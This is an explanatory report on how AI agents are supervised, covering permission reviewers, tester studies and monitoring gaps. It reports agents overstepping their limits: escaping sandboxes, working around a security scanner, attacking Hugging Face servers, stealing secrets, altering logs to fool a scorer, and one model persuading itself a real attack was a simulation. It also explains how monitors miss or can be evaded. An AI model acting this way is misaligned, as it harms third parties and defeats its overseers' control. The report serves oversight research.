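Auto-review was tested only on cases that OpenAI wrote, and auto mode only on cases that Anthropic collected from real sessions, so their respective figures of 9.7 and 17 per cent don't show that Auto-review is better. Trębacz and colleagues also report that human and automated testers found ways to mislead Auto-review, and do not present it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. That would need other safeguards, such as monitoring whole trajectories.

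### AmPermBench and ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an independent test of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts covering four routine tasks: cancelling computing jobs, deleting old stored files, deleting old code branches and restarting faulty services. The prompts vary in how specific they are, how many targets they seem to cover and how serious a mistake would be.

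One prompt asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The system contains the right job along with several that have similar names, and a fixed rule based on the ticket, owner and environment determines which one the agent may cancel. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran each prompt once in an isolated copy of the system. It attempted 253 actions that would change something, of which 142 were unsafe:

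| Job | Unsafe actions | Missed | Safe actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 17 | 57 | 6 |
| Deleting stored files | 84 | 78 | 4 | 1 |
| Deleting branches | 22 | 17 | 10 | 2 |
| Restarting services | 4 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| Total | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

Auto mode missed some of the unsafe changes because it does not review edits made with the agent's file-editing tools. The agent made 93 of the 253 changes this way, and 51 of those 93 were unsafe. This usually happened when the agent could not find the command it needed and instead edited a file that recorded the state of the system.

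The test environment probably exaggerates this problem. Its commands were simulated and sometimes hard for the agent to find, and the records were in the project folder, whereas many companies keep such records on a server. But the exemption itself is real, and according to Anthropic's current documentation, it still applies to all but certain protected files.

The reviewer also passed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did examine (70 per cent), so unexamined file edits explain only some of its misses. If auto mode had caught every unsafe edit, it would still have missed 45 per cent of all the unsafe actions. The branch deletion results are especially relevant to the repository agent. The deletions all used ordinary commands that the reviewer could see, and it passed 17 of the 22 unsafe ones. Anthropic gives vague requests to clean up branches and cancel jobs as examples of what auto mode should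 block.

The reviewer may have missed some of these actions because it receives limited context. For example, it receives a command to delete a particular branch but not the earlier listing that shows who owns the branch. Ji and colleagues suspect that it responds to the size of an operation instead of checking whether each target is authorised. It missed 94 per cent of unsafe actions on prompts that named a single target and 78 per cent on those with the widest wording. The mix of jobs also differed between these groups, so the comparison is only weak evidence for their explanation.

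Overall, auto mode made little difference. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with it and 38 without any approval system. With one run per task, that gap could easily be due to chance. A language model also judged the individual actions and agreed with a human checker on 44 of the 50 sampled.

### Why 17 per cent and 81 per cent can both be right

The two miss rates were measured on different kinds of actions. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 noticed oversteps, which occurred during ordinary work, where an overstep may look quite different from what the user requested. Ji and colleagues built tasks in which the right and wrong targets look almost the same. Their 81 per cent includes edits that never went to the reviewer, but excluding them lowers the figure only to 70 per cent, so most of the gap between the two rates comes from the choice of cases.

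A reviewer's overall miss rate depends on the mix of obvious and subtle oversteps it sees. Suppose a reviewer misses 10 per cent of obvious oversteps and 70 per cent of subtle ones. If one overstep in ten is subtle, it misses 16 per cent overall. If every overstep is subtle, the same reviewer misses 70 per cent. An operator would need to know how often its own users give ambiguous instructions before choosing between the two figures. Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's and should not be applied to ordinary traffic.

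The wording of a task also affects how often an agent oversteps. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) compared two versions of harmless tasks, one with a statement of what the user had consented to and one without. Claude Code never overstepped when the statement was present, but overstepped in 17.1 per cent of cases without it (a figure unrelated to Anthropic's 17 per cent). A team that writes down what its agent may do could therefore reduce the number of oversteps a reviewer has to catch.

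Even when the request is clear, a script can do harm that its command doesn't reveal. This is also a problem for ContrAgent's rules. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode's design on tasks that included such hidden harm. On one general set of tasks, 14.8 per cent ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7 per cent without approval. On tasks where the harm was inside a tool, the figures were 62.7 and 71.6 per cent. The agent and the reviewer both used other companies' models, so the results are better evidence of what a reviewer can learn from the text of a command than of how the product performs.

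### People against the reviewer

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans in August 2026, and later on its other plans. Its main evidence was a study of 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a specially prepared environment. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request, but nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

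Anthropic reports that the testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Auto mode blocked 800 that a person approved, and people blocked six that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
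| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The table also shows that these testers would add little as a second check. A tester and auto mode together would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

Fatigue within a session explains only part of the result, because even early in a session the testers blocked just 17 per cent or so of the dangerous commands. The share fell to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, though the people who reached 50 requests may have differed from those who finished sooner.

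The study probably overstates how careless developers are in their own work. The testers had no code or customers of their own to protect, and might reasonably have assumed that a test environment was safe. They may also have wanted to finish quickly. The comparison probably also favors auto mode, since a clearly dangerous command is easier to judge than a subtle overstep, such as deleting a colleague's branch. Anthropic reports no false alarm rate for the testers or auto mode in this study, although the earlier test on 10,000 real calls suggests that auto mode does not simply block more of everything.

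The study is good evidence that routine approval by inattentive people is a weak safeguard. It doesn't show how auto mode compares with a developer who reads each request carefully, which is the comparison that matters for a production database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety system had flagged and whose users had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm at least that severe that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per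 cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode.

This is the evidence in the August announcement that comes closest to real operating conditions, but it is hard to interpret because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions. They depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged as well as on how many harmful ones occurred. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions and 24 in each caused serious harm. If the system flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though auto mode had prevented nothing. These numbers are invented, and the true ones may favour auto mode. To rule out this explanation, Anthropic would have to publish the number of flagged sessions and the total number of sessions in each mode.

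Users also chose their own mode. Developers working on sensitive systems may have kept manual approval because mistakes there would be more serious, and their sessions would contain more severe harm for reasons unrelated to the reviewer. Randomly assigning the mode, at least among users willing to accept either, would remove this problem.

### The outside tests Anthropic cites

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened auto mode against the attacks that had succeeded, mainly by giving the reviewer more information about the project. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those that the old version had caught.

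Anthropic says the overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. That average includes the attacks it had used to improve the reviewer. If the old version also missed 12 per cent of the unseen attacks, the reported changes imply that the new version misses about 8 per cent of them. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks of the same general kind, which most of the constructed tests in earlier sections could not show.

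Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection with ten attempts at each of 72 attacks. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models with auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83 per cent succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03 per cent with full access and no reviewer.

The result shows little about what auto mode contributes, because even without it the latest Claude models resisted all but 0.09 per cent of attacks. Auto-review had a clearer effect, cutting successful attacks from about 137 to 42.

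Even with no successes in 72 attacks, the chance that a similar new attack succeeds could be as high as about 4 per cent, using the same calculation as for Gupta's ten safe calls and counting each attack as a single trial. The test also used a shared browser connection without the protections in either company's own version, and OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time the results appeared.

### Anthropic's interest in the result

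Anthropic has a commercial reason to favour auto mode, which lets agents work for longer without stopping. The company reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25 per cent more pull requests, but this may be because enthusiastic users adopted it first. Anthropic also published the evidence in the announcement of the new default, and commissioned or took part in the outside tests it cites.

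The claim that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure goes beyond the published results, because only the tester study and the session comparison include people who approved actions by hand. Apollo compared two versions of auto mode, and Trajectory Labs compared agents with and without an automatic reviewer. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts the argument about approval fatigue but wants more independent confirmation of the security claims.

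## Case reports from developers' own use of agents

AI companies also use agents in their own research and testing, often for days and with fewer safeguards than a customer's agent would have. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both described failures of such agents. These accounts cover live systems and real damage, which most tests leave out, but they come mainly from the companies whose supervision failed.

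### A model that kept trying

In July 2026 OpenAI described a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a mathematical conjecture of Paul Erdős, and OpenAI was allowing limited, monitored internal use. When the model met a restriction, it often looked for a way past it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behavior.

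In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit publicly on the code-hosting site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its result. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

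In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to obtain them. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it worked around the scanner. It stated its purpose openly in its comments to the user and its written reasoning. A gate that checked actions one at a time could have approved each step, but anyone reading the whole run would have seen the problem.

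OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes:

- It turned the failures it had observed into new adversarial evaluations.
- It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and found that the model then stayed aligned for longer.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's limit or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.
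- It gave users a clearer view of long sessions, including the actions taken and the monitor's interventions.

The monitor addresses a gap in reviewers such as Auto-review, which judge single requests. But after a pause, the person who wants the task finished still makes the decision. Like the testers in Anthropic's study, that person may approve without looking closely, though they may pay more attention to a rare pause than to a routine request.

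OpenAI reports that progress on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use, but gives no figures for either. It also made several changes before restoring access, so the later good behaviour doesn't show which of them helped.

### What the replay test can support

Before restoring access, OpenAI reconstructed the environments of a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved, then ran the model again with the new safeguards. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and that its reviewers judged all the missed ones to be low severity.

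OpenAI gives three examples of the misses. In one, the model started a second coding session with the usual approvals switched off, although the job did not require it. In another, it found that a resource had disappeared and began exploring other running machines. Some were its own user's, but it also tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. In the third, it ran a command to end every process it had permission to end on a shared computing system, but the command timed out before taking effect.

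The low rating seems to depend partly on how these cases turned out. A failed attempt to enter a colleague's machine does little damage, but it is still an attempt to exceed the agent's authority. The timeout was luck, and a supervisor can't count on the next command failing. Rating each miss by the harm it could have done would be more useful.

OpenAI does not give the number of environments, reruns or misaligned actions, so readers cannot calculate a miss rate from the test. If the safeguards caught ten serious actions out of ten, the result would be as inconclusive as Gupta's ten safe calls. Since the model does not always repeat its misconduct, even a fair number of reruns might have produced only a few serious actions.

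The choice of cases is another weakness, as it was in Yu and colleagues' replay, because OpenAI had studied these incidents when it designed the safeguards. The set also contains only misconduct that somebody noticed. OpenAI could at least run the monitor on the original recordings, where the misconduct certainly occurred. Neither the recordings nor the reruns would show how often the monitor raises false alarms during ordinary work. That rate matters because OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt less.

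The replay does support the narrower conclusion that the new safeguards could detect at least some failures the old ones had let through. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. It doesn't say how many runs there were in that time, so a failure rate of one in a thousand could easily have gone unnoticed.

### The Hugging Face incident

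OpenAI published that account on July 20, 2026, the same day its staff found evidence that OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not say in the account whether the long-running model was involved.

The attack began with ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards to measure what its models could do, and relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. The agents got past both restrictions. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

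In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of the investigators work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

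Impossible tasks were an important cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents could already produce the required answer by cheating, but expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The attack could not have improved the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they obtained their answers.

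OpenAI already had monitors that could read this kind of reasoning. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says these monitors covered many of the company's main training runs and a significant majority of its employees' use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. The evaluations also ran without auto-review, the production instructions and the filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests.

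A capability test can justify turning off a filter that would block the skill being tested. It gives much less reason to turn off a monitor that only watches and alerts staff, because it need not change the score. The evaluation ran highly persistent agents with weakened safeguards and less monitoring than an employee's routine coding session received.

### Warnings that did not stop the runs

OpenAI's ordinary security tools were still running, and staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack:

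| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board or see its significance |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run and another improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
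| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | They rebuilt the service and withdrew the agents' credentials, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | OpenAI learned of the breach that Hugging Face had announced the day before | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected |
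| July 19 | A security alert flagged unusual account activity | Responders stopped the evaluations that day and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The first sighting came more than six weeks before the attack, and the June alert came two weeks before it. Detection worked both times, but the people who saw the warnings either did not stop the agents or did not pass on what they knew. The July 5 responders treated the problem as a compromised service. Rebuilding that service removed the old message board, but the agents had a new one within days.

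The delay also affected the internal research model, which had trained during the weeks when agents could use the unauthorised board and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe its infrastructure had become more common over one of the training runs, and that some had earned rewards. Training had therefore strengthened the habits that later appeared in the evaluation. In Chen and colleagues' map, part of the failure began in the creation stage, although staff first connected it with serious harm during the operation stage.

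Slow escalation allowed further damage on July 19. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Before then, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took control of one of the machines running their environment. Under a rule requiring a pause within 30 minutes, the agents would have been halted by about 12:35, roughly two hours before the theft that OpenAI records at 14:43.

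OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

### What outsiders could confirm

Wijk and colleagues did not investigate why the supervision failed. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from July 7 or later. The agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its remedies. OpenAI is therefore the main source for which monitors were off and who saw which warning. Its statements are fairly credible because they embarrass the company, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that the list of missed warnings is complete.

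Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of its models. They could not question the main model. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) also note this limitation in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which argues for deeper outside access. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents for much of the reading. Those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself joined the attack, was deliberately deceiving them.

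The investigators also found that agents had altered the record of some of their tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. This finding affects almost every monitor in the earlier sections. The alterations found were small, obvious tests. The agents' reasoning showed that they wanted to fool the automatic scorer, with little sign that they meant to fool human reviewers.

OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless the monitors read a different record. Either way, a supervisor needs telemetry from a part of the system the agent can't reach.

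### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, the requirement covers all tool use. Severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

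In June the run continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the run unless staff can show that it is harmless. The benefit depends on how the system grades severity, since an alert graded too low would not start the time limit. False alarms also become more disruptive, and if they are frequent, staff may start dismissing them quickly, much as developers do with approval requests.

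The agents took less than 13 hours to go from a single compromised process at Hugging Face to high-level access across several groups of servers, so a fast response matters. OpenAI is building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and tools to stop a whole category of runs at once. It is also writing rules on who must be told about misconduct and who may approve a restart. Approval matters because the people who restarted the tests on July 7 had fixed the service without understanding what the agents were doing.

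According to its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It is training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. No results have been published yet for any of these measures, and several were still being built when OpenAI described them.

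OpenAI does offer three retrospective tests:

- It says that its current monitoring of reasoning would have paged staff more than a day before the breach.
- It ran Auto-review on some of the recorded runs and reports that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.
- In a new evaluation, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with production software and instructions.

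The first result has the same weakness as the replay test, because OpenAI used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitor more sensitive to this kind of behaviour. A page would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and in June they did not.

The third result suggests that production settings make a large difference, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives no counts. It names ChatGPT as the production software in its summary but Codex in its technical report. Even a hundredfold reduction may be too small when many agents run together. If one agent in 100 would otherwise compromise a shared system, that reduction would lower the rate to one in 10,000, which is still about two agents in a batch of 20,000. One such agent may be enough to affect many others, since agents in the July incident shared what they found with hundreds of others.

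### Anthropic's undetected incidents

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic began reviewing records of its own evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were deliberately run without cybersecurity safeguards in an environment supplied by another company. A configuration error had left that environment connected to the internet.

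The earliest incident took place in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to a follow-up letter from the office of US Representative Casar that summarised Anthropic's answers. The office also argues that nothing in those answers suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is a critic's inference, but the order of events supports it, since the review began only after a competitor's disclosure.

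In one case, Claude Mythos 5 was about to publish a software package. It correctly reasoned that this would be a real attack if its environment were real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. That passage would have given a monitor a strong reason to stop the run. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, but nobody reviewed them until July.

The case also shows a risk in MI9's strongest form of containment, which moves an agent into a simulated environment. An agent that often works in simulations may treat a real system as another simulation. Operators therefore need to enforce the boundary between the two themselves instead of relying on the agent to recognise it.

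The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident on August 4. During the institute's testing, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so fixing a faulty connection would not have prevented this incident.

In late August Anthropic announced new rules for outside testers and changes to containment and monitoring. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and planned an independent review with METR. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) lists real-time monitoring, stronger sandboxes and stricter controls on training among the additions. Real-time monitoring addresses the three-month delay most directly, provided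 it also covers evaluations run by other companies.

In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Like OpenAI's new evaluations, these tests should catch a repeat of known misconduct, but Anthropic says the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release.

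Safeguards other than agent monitors can also have gaps in coverage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an 11-month gap, ending in April 2026, in a safeguard against misuse. That safeguard serves a different purpose from agent monitors, but in both cases a company did not apply a working control to part of its own activity.

### Why good detectors still let agents through

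Controlled experiments rarely reveal such gaps, because the researchers switch the monitor on for every run. She and colleagues, for instance, counted a misaligned action as caught when ProvenanceGuard flagged it. In a company, the flag must also reach someone who acts in time. The share of misconduct that supervision stops is roughly:

share stopped = share monitored × share of that flagged × share of flags acted on in time

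If a monitor covers 80 per cent of misconduct and flags 90 per cent of the misconduct it covers, and staff act in time on half of the flags, supervision stops 36 per cent of misconduct. Flagging all the misconduct it covers would raise this only to 40 per cent, whereas acting in time on every flag would double it to 72 per cent. In the ExploitGym runs, the reasoning monitor covered none of the misconduct, so its accuracy made no difference.

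The cases don't provide the numbers needed for this formula. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, but OpenAI withheld the exact figure. The 1,200 agents on the message board would be 6 per cent of 20,000 agents, but only 1.5 per cent of 80,000. Neither percentage would apply to ordinary use, because these agents had weakened safeguards, unusually large budgets and many impossible tasks.

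Comparing companies by the number of incidents they report would also be misleading, because a company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes the results will appear worse than one that does neither. Anthropic's count, for example, was zero until it looked for incidents.

### When written reasoning becomes less informative

OpenAI's main remedy depends on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second model reads the reasoning that an agent writes as it works. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' reasoning was unusually easy to monitor. Before joining the attack, some agents wrote that it was outside their task or unethical, and others gave the same reasons for refusing to join. Records of the agents' actions alone would have shown much less about why they were working together.

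In September 2026 OpenAI reported that this source of evidence was weakening. Its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Monitorability here means how much a model's written reasoning reveals about its misconduct. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

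In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI says that models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so it is better evidence that the model can do so than that it tends to. OpenAI found no sign that the models hide messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

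A newer model that misbehaves less often can still leave more misconduct undetected if its reasoning is harder to read. In an invented example, an older model breaks a restriction in 10 of every 1,000 runs and the monitor misses 10 per cent of these, so one goes undetected. A newer model breaks it in only 5 of every 1,000 runs, but the monitor misses 30 per cent, so an average of 1.5 go undetected. OpenAI's real figures may be more favourable, but a supervisor still needs to track both the rate of misconduct and the monitor's miss rate after each model update.

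OpenAI's broadest monitoring requirement applies to Astra-class models, whose reasoning is harder to monitor. Using other signals could reduce the dependence on this reasoning. The alerts on June 27 and July 19 came from security tools that monitored network and account activity, and auto mode's reviewer is designed to ignore the agent's explanations. Such tools can detect a forbidden action but may miss a harmful plan made up of permitted actions.

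Astra uses a looped Transformer, a network that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, which lets a model do more of its computation without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning became completely opaque. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

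## Outside assessments and legal duties to monitor

Most published figures on how well AI companies monitor their own agents come from the companies, which choose what to count. OpenAI once reported that less than 0.1 per cent of its agent traffic went unmonitored. Charnock and colleagues cite this figure to show that high coverage in one category of activity can leave gaps elsewhere. Outside researchers later examined OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models and estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of their traffic qualified for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. By that estimate, at least 6 per cent went unmonitored, 60 times OpenAI's figure. Both numbers may be right, because they probably describe different sets of agents, but readers could not have inferred the outside estimate from OpenAI's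 figure.

The outside estimate came from an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Most outside evaluators test a model through a remote connection before its release. These tests can show what the model can do, but not whether the developer's monitor reads a particular agent's activity or whether anyone responds to its alerts. An embedded evaluator can send test traffic through the live monitoring system, read the rules that determine which agents get the strongest monitors, and ask staff how they handled past alerts, then check their answers against the logs. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

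### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026 David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer's internal systems. METR (2026) reports that Rein found agent activity that escaped monitoring, including work by subagents, and that he could reliably mislead the monitors. A misaligned agent could also sometimes have obtained a small amount of unmonitored computing power, if it knew facts about the monitoring that models usually have trouble guessing. Anthropic closed the subagent gap within 24 hours and has patched some of the other weaknesses. Rein suspected that at least 5 to 20 basic weaknesses remained.

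Rein concluded that the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model within days or weeks, but that its chance of catching any particular attack was much lower. If a monitor catches 20 per cent of attacks and an agent makes ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one detection is 89 per cent, but on average eight attempts go undetected. That may be good enough if the early attacks do little harm, but he warned that some missed attacks could prepare the way for larger sabotage.

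The agents of the time were poor attackers. Rein gave them 32 ideas for getting round Anthropic's controls, 16 that a human had judged good and 16 bad, and asked them to tell the good from the bad. The best agent got 59 per cent right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. A human researcher who works on monitoring scored about 90 per cent on 12 of the same questions.

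Rein acknowledged that much of his confidence in the monitoring depended on the agents not knowing how it worked. A more capable model might work this out, and a model trained on the company's code might already know. His reassuring findings therefore apply to the models of early March 2026 and might not hold for later ones, even if the monitors stay the same.

METR says that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's own report on sabotage risks. But the exercise involved one person and covered only some of the company's systems. Charnock and colleagues point out that the published account doesn't mention any test of whether staff acted on alerts. OpenAI's supervision failed at this stage in June. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, and some METR staff saw a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May, but outsiders still have to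 rely on what it chose to publish.

### Two visits to OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues spent six days investigating the agents' conduct, but not OpenAI's safeguards. Their investigation shows how demanding such work can be even when the developer cooperates. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators had planned to spend two days on site, and that their AI-assisted analysis used roughly $400,000 worth of model access. That is about $300 for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, although the total also covered messages from the agents' board.

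The investigators could not directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10 per cent of the agents' activity, because some environments had reset and some runs had ended early. Even with access like an employee's, investigators cannot review records that the company failed to keep.

METR and Redwood Research also tested OpenAI's monitoring directly, with one researcher each, in a separate pilot from July 21 to August 11. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and a possible way for Codex agents to act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

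The pilot produced a 61-page report for OpenAI and a broad summary for the public. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The evaluators expect future assessments to be more transparent.

The estimate of 75 to 94 per cent came from this pilot and describes the system as it stood on or before July 21. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring during the visit, so coverage may now be higher. But the estimate counts traffic eligible for monitoring, which a monitor does not necessarily read, so the share actually monitored in July may have been lower.

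One or two people found new weaknesses at each company in three weeks, which is good evidence that the companies' own testing had missed some. It is much weaker evidence of how many remain, because neither exercise covered the whole system.

### Evaluators who stay

In September 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed replacing such visits with continuous assessment. Developers constantly change their monitors, permissions and models, so a finding can be out of date soon after the evaluator leaves. Evaluators who stayed could check whether a fix had worked and whether it still worked after the next update.

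The proposal covers monitoring, the security controls on internal agents, and the alignment of models during training and use. Evaluators would have the same access as staff who do similar work, and the developer would have to give a reason for refusing a request. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not criticism, and the evaluators would state whether a redaction affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board.

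Developers have reason to hesitate, partly because an evaluator on site may see or overhear valuable secrets. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can supply the computers, escort visitors and impose a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Ordinary employees can often move directly to a rival, so an evaluator under strict terms might pose less risk than they do.

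Working on site may also be safer than remote access. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and, in a separate incident, had probed its computer systems. It believes they did not reach any sensitive information.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could presumably demand an evaluator's findings too. If assessments stay voluntary, only the companies that agree to them take on this risk. The risk is real for OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued the company, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

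Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear this risk, since outside assessments are partly meant to find improprieties. They also mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. Developers would have the most reason to use such a clause when the findings were worst, so evaluators should at least be free to announce that a developer has used one.

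Third, assessments take up the time of engineers and lawyers, and few organisations are qualified to carry them out. Charnock and colleagues expect standard contracts to reduce the work and growing demand to produce more evaluators. That may happen eventually, but METR took part in all three early assessments and is included in both programmes that followed.

### What the companies agreed to

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments and that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

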